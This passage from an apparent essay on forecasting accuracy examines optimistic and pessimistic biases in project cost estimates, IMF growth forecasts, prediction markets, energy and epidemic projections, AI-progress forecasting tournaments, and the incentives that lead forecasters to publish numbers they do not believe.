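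The simulations show that selection could explain much of the record, but not that it does. The explanation requires decision-makers to pay attention to the estimates, and Eliasson and Fosgerau acknowledge studies in which the benefit-cost ratio had little or no influence on which projects were chosen. They reply that cost by itself nearly always matters because money is scarce, and that planners drop many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate.

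The timing of the Swedish cost increases fits this explanation. If the government effectively selects a project when it enters the plan, its estimated cost should rise afterwards as engineers learn more. By the go-ahead, when few projects drop out, the estimate should be about right. But the same pattern would appear if early optimism faded as engineers learned more, or if projects grew during design. The 4% average overrun is evidence against optimism that lasts until construction.

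Selection may also have exaggerated the planning fallacy in the study of everyday tasks, where Buehler and colleagues asked students to name tasks they intended to finish within a week. A task that will take two weeks is more likely to be named if the student underestimates it, so some of the gap between 5.8 and 10.7 days could appear even if students' forecasts for all their tasks were right on average. Students were also too optimistic about the computer exercise and their theses, but selection can't explain those results, because the researchers assigned the exercise to everyone and each student had only one thesis.

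### Are official growth forecasts optimistic?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors their economies, publishes growth forecasts for all its member countries, regardless of their prospects. The selection effect that inflates forecasts for approved projects therefore can't explain a bias in these forecasts.

Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, compared the IMF's forecasts of the following year's growth with actual growth from 1990 to 2016. The forecasts were 0.58 percentage points too high on average. For forecasts averaged over three years, the median error was also positive, at 0.47 points. The typical forecast was therefore too high, and the bias did not come only from a few large errors caused by wars and financial collapses.

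They also found that the IMF had forecast 456 recessions, defined as years in which output per person fell, whereas 1,094 occurred. The IMF had predicted only 258 of those a year ahead. This is weaker evidence of optimism than the average error, because even a forecaster who is not reluctant to forecast bad news can predict too few recessions. Suppose a country that usually grows has a 25% chance of recession each year, and nothing indicates which years will be bad. The best central forecast is then growth every year, so an unbiased forecaster would predict no recessions, although one would occur every four years on average.

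The optimism of an IMF forecast depends partly on who makes it. An official called a mission chief leads the IMF's team for each country and helps set the country's forecast, and the IMF regularly moves these officials between countries. Beaudry and Willems identified 475 chiefs who had led teams for more than one country. When a country received a chief whose forecasts for other countries had been unusually optimistic, its own forecasts tended to become more optimistic too. The chiefs may differ in temperament, but they also use different methods, and some may have strategic reasons for an optimistic forecast.

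Beaudry and Willems also estimated that excessive optimism makes later recessions more likely, apparently because governments and private borrowers take on more debt. If they are right, the borrowing that follows an overly high growth forecast can push growth further below it.

Other forecasters' records are less one-sided. Campbell and Moore found little sign of optimism among the economists in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Bobasu and Pierluigi (2026), in *Learning from misses*, examined projections by staff of the European Central Bank and the euro area's national central banks. The euro area economy tended to grow faster than the staff projected in the calm years before the pandemic and more slowly from 2023. A researcher with data from only one of these periods might have mistaken a run of similar errors for a lasting bias. The IMF record is longer, but its errors aren't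 independent either, because a worldwide recession pushes growth below forecast in many countries at once.

### Does wanting an outcome make it seem likelier?

Students want to finish early and governments want growth, but this doesn't show that desire makes their forecasts more favourable. They may be optimistic only because they think about their plans and neglect past results. A football supporter who expects her team to win may want it to win, but she may also know more about the team than most people. To test whether desire itself affects forecasts, a researcher has to change what people want while keeping their knowledge the same.

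*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes the direct evidence that desire biases forecasts as clear in several settings, but more mixed than the idea's familiarity suggests. In some studies, wishful forecasts persisted despite months of feedback and rewards for accuracy. Bettors back the outcomes they want against the odds, although a supporter may bet on her team for fun without expecting it to win. Desire can also bias forecasts through the planning fallacy. In other research, incentives to finish a task quickly made people predict earlier completion, because they paid more attention to their plans and less to their past experience.

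Chen and colleagues' own study used data from Manifold, a website where people trade on yes-or-no questions with play money. The price of a "yes" share serves as the crowd's probability. The study compared 6,150 markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday, with markets about external events. Final prices in the personal markets implied that 49.4% would resolve "yes", but only 45.0% did, a gap of 4.4 percentage points. The gap for external markets was 0.9 points. The difference between these gaps fell from 3.5 points to 2.2 when the researchers compared markets at the same price and allowed for their size and timing. Among markets that ended between 20% and 80%, where the outcome was still in doubt, the gap was 9.4 points for personal markets and 1.2 points for external ones.

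Chen and colleagues conclude that the overstatement arose through trading, because the personal markets were not overpriced relative to external ones when they opened. But their averages suggest that traders in personal markets mainly failed to lower a starting price that was too high. Nearly all markets opened at the site's default price of 50%, although only 45.0% of the personal questions and 41.9% of the external ones resolved "yes". By the close, the average price had fallen to 42.8% in external markets but had barely moved in personal ones. Where the person never traded, other people's orders raised the price of goals on the first day by only 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error.

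Traders marked down questions about outcomes the person wouldn't want, such as a relapse or an illness, by 6.4 points on the first day, as one would expect if they were hoping on the person's behalf. Another possible explanation is that traders know most such misfortunes are uncommon, but not how often a particular stranger keeps a resolution. The comparison is tentative because the keyword rule for identifying questions about unwanted outcomes caught only about half of them.

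Two other results fit ignorance better than wishful thinking. The overpricing didn't depend on whether traders had previously interacted with the person, although friends should have stronger hopes than strangers. Contact on a website is a crude measure of friendship, however. The people whose futures were at stake also accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the eventual outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of external markets. Much of their contribution came on the final day, when they may already have known whether they would succeed.

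The observers in Buehler and colleagues' last study had more information than Manifold's traders. They knew the student's deadline, and two of the three groups also learned how close to past deadlines that student had usually finished. Even the group without this record expected the work to take longer than the student predicted, perhaps because the researchers had shown them the student's own forecast and they doubted it.

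## When are forecasts too gloomy or too slow?

Planners and growth forecasters are mostly too optimistic. Other forecasters have erred in the opposite direction, by expecting too much harm or too little change. People often call both errors pessimism. They can occur together, since someone who expects farming to improve slowly may also expect famine, but either can occur alone.

### Ehrlich's wager with Simon

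The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed a small fraction of that number. The economist Julian Simon thought Ehrlich underestimated people's ability to find new supplies and substitutes, and in 1980 the two men bet on the prices of five metals. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bet that the total inflation-adjusted price would rise over ten years. The loser would pay the winner the change in price. *Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) reports that the price fell by 36% and Ehrlich paid Simon.

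Most environmental economics textbooks tell this story, and some commentators treat it as proof that scarcity isn't a serious problem. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) works out who would have won the same bet in other periods since 1900. Ehrlich would have won in 61.2% of the 98 ten-year periods up to 2007, and in 59.0% of the 83 twenty-five-year periods. The decade he actually bet on was one of the 15 worst for him.

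Those percentages rest on less evidence than it may seem from the number of periods, because the periods overlap. Those that start in 1950 and 1951, for example, share nine of their ten years, and the data contain only ten separate decades. If each decade were a coin toss, Ehrlich would have a 38% chance of winning at least six. McClintick and Emmett, whose earlier article Kiel and colleagues cite, found that Simon would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, and the century as a whole. The data end in 2007, during a commodity boom that helped Ehrlich's side in the latest periods.

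Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, finds that Simon would also have won the 1980s wager on a basket of 42 commodities. However, commodity prices tend to fall together in a recession, so 42 prices over one decade provide far fewer than 42 independent tests. *Better lucky than good* treats Simon as having sold Ehrlich's basket short, and a short seller profits from a fall in price whatever its cause. Cartels, speculation and the business cycle all move metal prices. The wager is therefore weak evidence about scarcity, and weaker still about whether Ehrlich was a pessimist by temperament. His famine forecast is better evidence of excessive gloom, because it predicted harm directly and was wrong by a wide margin.

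### The Ebola projections of 2014

In September 2014, Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. They projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. The two countries had reported fewer than 20,000 by that date, or under 50,000 after the same correction, which multiplies reported cases by 2.5.

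The CDC calculated the 1.4 million for a scenario in which governments did nothing more and people didn't change their behaviour. In another of its scenarios, 70% of patients received care in treatment units or other settings that reduced transmission, and the epidemic was almost over by the same date. Many people read the 1.4 million as a forecast, and as a forecast it was far too gloomy.

Small differences in transmission separate these scenarios because cases were growing exponentially. The CDC expected about 8,000 cases by the end of September. Reaching 550,000 sixteen weeks later requires about six doublings, or one every 18 days. If each doubling had taken 30 days, the total would have been about 106,000.

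When a projection's condition isn't met, the outcome can't show whether the projection was right or wrong. A better test is whether the condition was likely to be met. In Liberia, new cases began to fall before most of the foreign-built treatment units had opened, which suggests that communities had already changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. People usually change their behaviour when they see their neighbours dying. Because the calculation assumed they wouldn't, it was a useful warning but a poor forecast. The CDC could have reduced the confusion by stating how likely it thought the condition was.

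### Why energy models were slow on solar power

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, publishes scenarios that readers treat as forecasts. Its main scenario in 2010 projected about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide in 2024. The world passed that level in January 2015 (Metayer, Breyer and Fell, 2015). Capacity at the end of 2010 was about 40 gigawatts, so the scenario implied growth of about 11% a year, while actual growth over the next four years was about 46% a year. By the end of 2024, the world had around 2,000 gigawatts, eleven times the projection.

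The IEA, like the CDC, can reply that its scenario was conditional, because it showed the effects of policies that governments had already adopted or announced. Later subsidies explain part of the error. But the IEA's solar projections remained too low for more than a decade, even though it repeatedly raised them, which suggests that its assumptions were flawed.

*The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* (Creutzig et al., 2017) found that energy models had consistently underestimated solar deployment. It attributed the growth they missed to rapid learning by manufacturers and to policies that supported solar in particular. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none reached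 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection implies a total fall of 23%, while the actual fall was about 80%.

Way and colleagues point to limits that modellers had built in, including cost floors. A cost floor is the lowest cost a model allows for a technology. Suppose a technology costs 100 today, its cost falls by 15% a year, and a modeller sets the floor at 50. The modelled cost reaches the floor in just over four years and stays there. After ten years, the actual cost is about 20, so the modelled cost is two and a half times the actual cost, even though the model used exactly the right rate of decline.

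Deployment limits, which cap how fast a technology can grow or how large a share of the market it can take, can also keep its forecast cost too high. Manufacturers cut costs as they gain experience, and modellers often assume that cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production doubles, a relationship called Wright's law. For solar power, the share has been roughly 20%. If capacity stands in for production, growth from 40 to 180 gigawatts is 2.2 doublings and cuts the cost by 38%. Growth from 40 to 2,000 gigawatts is 5.6 doublings and cuts it by 72%. In a model that caps solar deployment, the higher cost then seems to justify the low deployment.

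Modellers had reasons for these limits. A model that always picks the cheapest option may switch a whole country to one technology within a few years. In reality, permits, grid connections and factories would prevent such a fast switch. Every technology also stops getting cheaper eventually. But when a limit binds in every run of a model, that limit largely determines the forecast.

Statistical methods have also underestimated technological progress, so pessimism among experts can't be the whole explanation. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) compared experts' forecasts for six energy technologies with extrapolations from the cost data available at earlier dates, and checked both against costs in 2019. The extrapolations did better overall, so experts could have improved their forecasts by relying more on past trends.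 But both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. The extrapolations' errors probably came from changes in policy and markets that made costs fall faster than before.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Having the same people forecast in several fields helps to separate temperament from errors about a particular technology. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on the risks in question or superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects, with incentives both to be accurate and to argue persuasively. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known.

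Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table below gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

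| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a 2.3% chance can happen, and these four results are closer to one large surprise than to four, because the same improvements in language models raised all of them. But similar surprises had occurred before. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasting contests that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised between 2021 and 2023, in which the score on MATH landed in the far upper tail of what forecasters had thought possible. Superforecasters on one platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most. Machine learning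 researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

Some participants in the 2022 tournament reasoned in a similar way to the energy modellers who set deployment limits. Those who expected the most expensive AI training run of 2024 to cost less than $40 million argued that costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years and that companies couldn't sustain the recent increases for much longer. OpenAI's chief executive later said that training GPT-4, which the company released in 2023, had cost more than $100 million.

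On climate technology, the same two groups expected faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. These machines were already capturing nearly 0.01 million tonnes a year in 2022, so a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right. Most of the expected growth depended on large plants that companies had announced but not built, so the planning fallacy is a plausible cause of the error.

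Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both.

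*Long range subjective probability* (2016) notes that the political experts in Tetlock's earlier work also struggled to beat extrapolation from base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Cautious forecasts may therefore score well across a mixed set of questions even if they are badly wrong in one field.

### The expert panel on AI

The institute now runs a monthly survey solely about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the survey collects forecasts from computer scientists, economists and other specialists, and compares them with those of superforecasters and the public. Few of its questions have closed, but events have already outpaced some of the forecasts.

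In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI system's score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has since scored 33%, so the 2026 result will be at least that high. However, according to a note to the article, this set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The best score for a single model therefore rose from 7% to 33%, but GPT-5.2 solved only two more problems than the earlier models had solved together.

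This kind of noise matters less for the panel's forecasts about longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a system can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The public's median was already too low, and the other two groups' medians allowed for only slight progress in the remaining seven months. The median expert's forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, but the figure doubled within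 three weeks of the survey's opening. A single new model can produce such a jump, so those three weeks are weak evidence about the long-run rate.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, scored its forecasts and his own in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reports that he forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. That was higher than most panellists' forecasts, but the score had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the panel forecast 14% for the end of 2025. Todd gives the actual score as 53%, and the institute gives a minimum of 33%.

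The panel's errors were smaller outside benchmarks. Todd says most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most also correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment by now. Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he chose which forecasts to discuss and had argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. But he says his own forecasts were too slow as well.

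He gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old and new trends. This was sensible given the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued and his forecasts were too slow. Second, he misread benchmark scores. When progress multiplies a low score by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees 2% become 4% and adds two points for each later step will expect 10% after three more steps, whereas doubling gives 32%. Doubling can't continue as the score nears 100%, so forecasters who assume it for too long will also be wrong.

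### Temperament, caution or the field?

General pessimism explains little of this record. The tournament's participants expected cheap hydrogen and large-scale carbon capture, which uniformly pessimistic forecasters would not have. Their slow forecasts for AI don't show pessimism either, because many people consider fast progress more dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on questions about the next three years and their estimates of the risk of long-term catastrophe. This doesn't settle whether fears of catastrophe are excessive, because few of the 38 questions measured anything like the feared harms.

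Caution about large changes explains more. It fits the solar projections, the AI benchmarks and the difference between superforecasters and experts. Superforecasters expected less change than experts on all four AI results and both climate technologies, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. But caution can't explain why they still overestimated the growth of carbon capture by a factor of 32.

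A forecaster can be too slow in one field even if she is well calibrated overall. Suppose she answers 100 questions, ten of them about AI, and gives a large change a 10% chance on every one. Ten large changes happen, eight of them in AI. Her forecasts match the overall frequency, but large changes happened in 80% of the AI questions and only about 2% of the others. Large collections of forecasts may show a similar pattern. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

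The evidence therefore best fits errors that vary by field, and sometimes within a field or a single person's forecasts. Energy forecasters expected solar power to grow more slowly than it did, and hydrogen to grow faster. Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts expected faster progress in robotics and game-playing than occurred, and slower progress in language. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021, mostly came true, while its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. The technical predictions relied on steady trends in computing and capability, and politics has few such trends.

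This conclusion rests on a handful of technologies over about fifteen years, and researchers tend to study the ones that surprised people. Still, it shows that the same correction doesn't suit every green technology. Someone who raised her forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture because solar forecasts had been too slow would have made them worse. It is also unclear how much of the caution was sincere, because forecasters may publish cautious numbers when an error in one direction would harm them more than an error in the other.

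## How do incentives change what forecasters publish?

Forecasters don't always publish what they believe. Employers, clients and audiences punish some errors more than others, so a forecaster with accurate beliefs may do best by publishing a biased number. A modeller who uses that number as an input then builds the bias into the model.

### When one kind of error costs more

Suppose a hospital manager forecasts how many beds she will need, and each bed too few costs four times as much as each bed too many. Adding one bed to her forecast saves four units of cost if demand is higher than her forecast, and adds one unit if it isn't. She should keep adding beds until the chance of higher demand falls to 20%, because four times 20% equals the remaining 80%. The best number to publish is the 80th percentile of the demand she expects. If she believes demand follows a normal curve with a mean of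 100 beds and a standard deviation of 20, that number is about 117. In general, if each unit too low costs a and each unit too high costs b, the best number is at the a/(a + b) point of the distribution.

The manager's forecasts will be 17 beds too high on average, although her beliefs are unbiased. If another department mistakes 117 for her average expectation and adds the same margin, its forecast is 134. A third department that does the same with 134 reaches about 150.

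An outsider who sees only the record may think the manager is irrational. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* argues that standard tests of forecasters' rationality can lead to the same mistake, because they treat errors in both directions as equally harmful. Even a small difference in harm can distort the results. For example, if a forecast that is too low does only 20% more harm than one that is too high by the same amount, the best forecast is 0.11 standard deviations above the mean. With 300 independent forecasts, a conventional test would detect this bias about half the time.

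Comparing easy and hard forecasts by the same person can help identify the cause of bias. Bias caused by unequal costs should shrink as uncertainty does. For example, if the manager's standard deviation fell from 20 to 5, her best forecast would fall from 117 to 104. The comparison isn't conclusive, because wishful thinking may also be strongest when facts are scarce.

### Why were some rain forecasts too wet?

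Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked about 169,000 forecasts for 42 places over 14 months from the website of the Weather Channel, a US television network. When the site gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

Unequal penalties are an obvious explanation for forecasts that overstate the chance of rain. People forget carrying an umbrella they didn't need, but they blame the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) quotes an article by the statistician Nate Silver in which Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, said that if its rain forecasts were unbiased, "we'd probably be in trouble".

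Rose had helped Bickel and Kim understand the channel's procedures, and they suggested that its software might be responsible. Meteorologists changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", instead of entering probabilities directly. The software then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. It classed any chance of precipitation up to 29% as dry, and seems to have treated all probabilities in that range as nearly equivalent.

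The errors don't fit a simple version of the penalty explanation. If a forecaster minimises squared error but counts errors on rainy days w times as heavily, the odds in her best forecast are w times the true odds of rain. Raising a 5.5% chance to a 20% forecast requires a w of about 4.3, which would also raise 40% to 74%. Yet Bickel and Kim found that same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. The penalty explanation could still be right if viewers complain mainly about rain on days with a low forecast.

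Commercial forecasters don't always predict too much rain. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined nearly 4.5 million Weather Channel forecasts from 2008 to 2010. On average, next-day forecasts slightly overstated the chance of rain, but forecasts for three to seven days ahead understated it. Bickel and his colleagues didn't examine same-day forecasts, which had shown one of the largest biases in the earlier study. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, found that two media sources in Oklahoma City also understated the chance of rain. When these sources forecast no chance of rain, it rained about 12% of the time.

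Bickel and colleagues report that The Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed users would take this as a sign of ignorance. But it rained on only about 22% of days, so a 50% chance would have been a strong warning. Eight days ahead, its site instead often gave a 60% chance, including for more than a fifth of the warm-season days that turned out dry.

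Forecasters may also hide their uncertainty to keep the public's trust. In April 1997, the US National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold back 52 feet. The agency's past errors implied about a 35% chance of the water overtopping them. If those errors were normally distributed, the 80% range was roughly 39 to 59 feet. The agency publicised only the 49-foot prediction, and the river reached 54 feet. According to the article Curry quotes, the forecasters later told researchers they had feared the public would lose confidence if they conveyed any uncertainty.

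### Following the crowd or standing out

A forecaster's reputation can also depend on what other forecasters publish. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers whose employers can't observe their ability directly. In the model, able managers tend to see the same useful evidence, while less able ones see only noise. Two managers who agree therefore look more able than two who disagree, and a manager who is wrong along with everyone else can blame bad luck. So the second manager to decide may copy the first even if her own evidence points the other way. If forecasters copy each other for the same reason, ten matching forecasts may contain little more information than one.

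In other markets, forecasters gain by standing out. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) assumes that economists have the same information, but some customers go to whoever did best last time. For example, ten economists might agree that growth has a 20% chance of being low, a 50% chance of being medium and a 30% chance of being high. Those who forecast correctly split a prize. If all ten say "medium", each expects 5% of the prize, and anyone who switches to "high" expects 30%. Nobody can gain by switching once two say "low", five say "medium" and three say "high", because each then expects 10%. The share of economists publishing each forecast then matches the probability of that outcome, even though all ten agree on the probabilities.

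The model implies that economists whose pay depends most on publicity should differ most from the consensus. Laster and colleagues found support for this in twenty years of forecasts of US output. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual, yet many forecasters regularly published numbers far from it.

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares the incentive to appear well informed with the incentive to win a forecasting contest. Suppose everyone initially expects growth of 2%, and an economist's private evidence, which is equally reliable, points to 4%. Her honest forecast is 3%. If clients assume she is honest, they will work out her private evidence from her forecast and later judge it against actual growth. She would like them to think her evidence pointed to 3%, her best guess of the outcome, so she publishes 2.5%, the honest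 forecast for someone with that evidence. If clients expect her to adjust her forecast this way, they won't take 2.5% at face value, and Ottaviani and Sørensen predict that she will publish a vague forecast instead. In a contest where only the most accurate forecaster wins, she should publish more than 3%, where she has fewer rivals.

Forecasters are therefore more likely to herd when they have to convince an employer or client of their ability, and to exaggerate when the best forecaster takes most of the reward. *Security analysts' career concerns and herding of earnings forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, and stayed closer to the consensus.

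### Analysts, budgets and building projects

Stock analysts often work for firms that earn money by selling the shares they analyse. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tracked analysts' moves between brokerage firms. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but so were analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus, even after allowing for accuracy. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts who covered companies whose shares their own firm had helped to sell. This is good evidence that firms reward optimism, but it doesn't establish that analysts exaggerate, because sincere optimists would earn the same reward.

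Governments can make a budget plan look affordable by forecasting fast growth. *Over-optimism in forecasts by official budget agencies and its implications* (Frankel, 2011) examined official forecasts in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of national output one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was larger in euro-area countries subject to limits on deficits. Finance ministers there have to raise taxes or cut spending if they forecast an excessive deficit, and a higher growth forecast can postpone both. In Chile, where independent panels supply key assumptions, official forecasts were not overly optimistic.

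These comparisons are consistent with an incentive to please, though countries that appoint independent panels may differ in other ways. The International Monetary Fund has no national budget to defend, but its growth forecasts were also too high, so incentives can't explain all of the optimism unless they affect outsiders too.

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl studied 258 transport projects and concluded that strategic misrepresentation best explained why costs were underestimated. They argued that honest errors would not have been mostly underestimates, and that planners would have learned from them over the seventy years the data covered.

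Neither argument proves that planners lied. The selection effect Eliasson and Fosgerau described could produce both patterns, because it lasts as long as cost estimates remain uncertain. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who stress design changes, also reject the charge of lying. Direct testimony is stronger evidence. Martin Wachs, a planning researcher, interviewed American officials, planners and consultants. Some told him they had revised forecasts until the numbers satisfied their superiors. His interviews show that misrepresentation happens, but not what share of cost overruns it causes.

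### Early events bring early rewards

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that a forecaster who prefers earlier rewards should overstate the chance of an event that would settle the question before its deadline. Suppose she forecasts whether a government will fall before the end of next year. If it falls in March, she can collect her prize or praise then, but if it survives, she has to wait until the deadline. If she values the earlier reward 1.2 times as much as the later one, she should turn a 50% chance into a forecast of 54.5%.

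A preference for earlier rewards makes forecast dates too early. Suppose an event is certain to happen within τ years and is equally likely at any time. A forecaster who discounts future rewards at a rate r maximises their expected reward by publishing a probability of (1 − e^(−rt))/(1 − e^(−rτ)) that it will happen by year t. If τ is 20, the honest median is 10 years, but a forecaster with a discount rate of 10% a year does best by publishing a median of about 5.7 years.

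Hoga and Lehmann tested the idea on Metaculus, a website where people forecast mainly for reputation points. They compared 775 questions with a fixed date, such as who will win an election, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. When forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on the others. The difference remained when they compared forecasts by the same people and balanced the topics. Their fitted model implies that an event with a 70% chance of happening receives an average forecast of about 70% if its date is fixed, and 79% if it can happen early.

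It is less clear that impatience causes the difference, because people may sincerely overestimate the chance of sudden change. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts were too low on a limited set of questions about whether an event would *not* happen, and that it is implausible for a cognitive bias to reverse with the wording. But this reversal is consistent with sincere overestimation, since someone who overestimates the chance that a government will fall should also underestimate the chance that it will survive.

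The difference also looks too large to be explained by impatience alone. For impatience to move a forecast from 70% to 79%, the forecaster must value a reward at the time of the event about 1.6 times as much as one at the deadline. Half of the forecasts covered no more than 118 days, and few people are likely to discount website points that steeply over a few months. But Hoga and Lehmann expect larger distortions in long-term forecasts, most of which weren't in their data because the questions were still open.

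They consider four remedies:

- Increase the reward for events that happen later. This requires knowing how much each forecaster discounts the future.
- Ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date, and pay nobody until then. Hoga and Lehmann prefer this remedy for its simplicity, but it loses detail about timing, and a distant date gives forecasters little reason to make an effort.
- Offer no rewards. Forecasters would then have less reason to be careful, and they would still care about their reputations.
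- Correct the forecasts afterwards. This requires knowing exactly how people misreport.

A fixed date can't delay informal rewards either. If a commentator predicts a war within ten years and it starts next month, people will praise her straight away.

### Do experts know what their peers think?

Experts may also keep quiet about views their colleagues would find strange. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people for the probability that computer systems capable of subjective experience will exist by 2040. Participants also guessed the median answer in their own field, and part of their pay depended on how accurate such guesses were.

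| Field | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 30.4% | 15% |

The 18 AI experts underestimated their peers' median by 18 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance. One explanation Caviola and Saad offer is that social or professional pressure discourages people from stating early dates, so belief in early dates seems rarer than it is. The participants may instead have thought they had special insight, or that other people were too conservative. Or the survey may have attracted people who expect digital minds early, and participants may not have allowed for this when they guessed.

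Selection is at least as plausible an explanation as social pressure. Caviola and Saad cite a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, in which the median date for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience was 2050. The AI experts in the smaller survey gave that probability for 2040, even though their definition was stricter and required a capacity for welfare roughly as high as a human's. Their guess of 32% may therefore have been reasonable for the field as a whole. The professional forecasters made the opposite mistake, but there were only seven of them. To test for social pressure, researchers would need to compare what the same experts say publicly and privately.

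### How can incentive be told from belief?

Economists have made a similar comparison between named and anonymous forecasts. *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) used an annual survey in which *Business Week* printed forecasters' names beside their numbers. As forecasters became older and more established, their forecasts moved further from the consensus and became less accurate. Stark (1997) repeated the test from an earlier version of Lamont's paper on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which doesn't reveal who made each forecast, and didn't find the same pattern.

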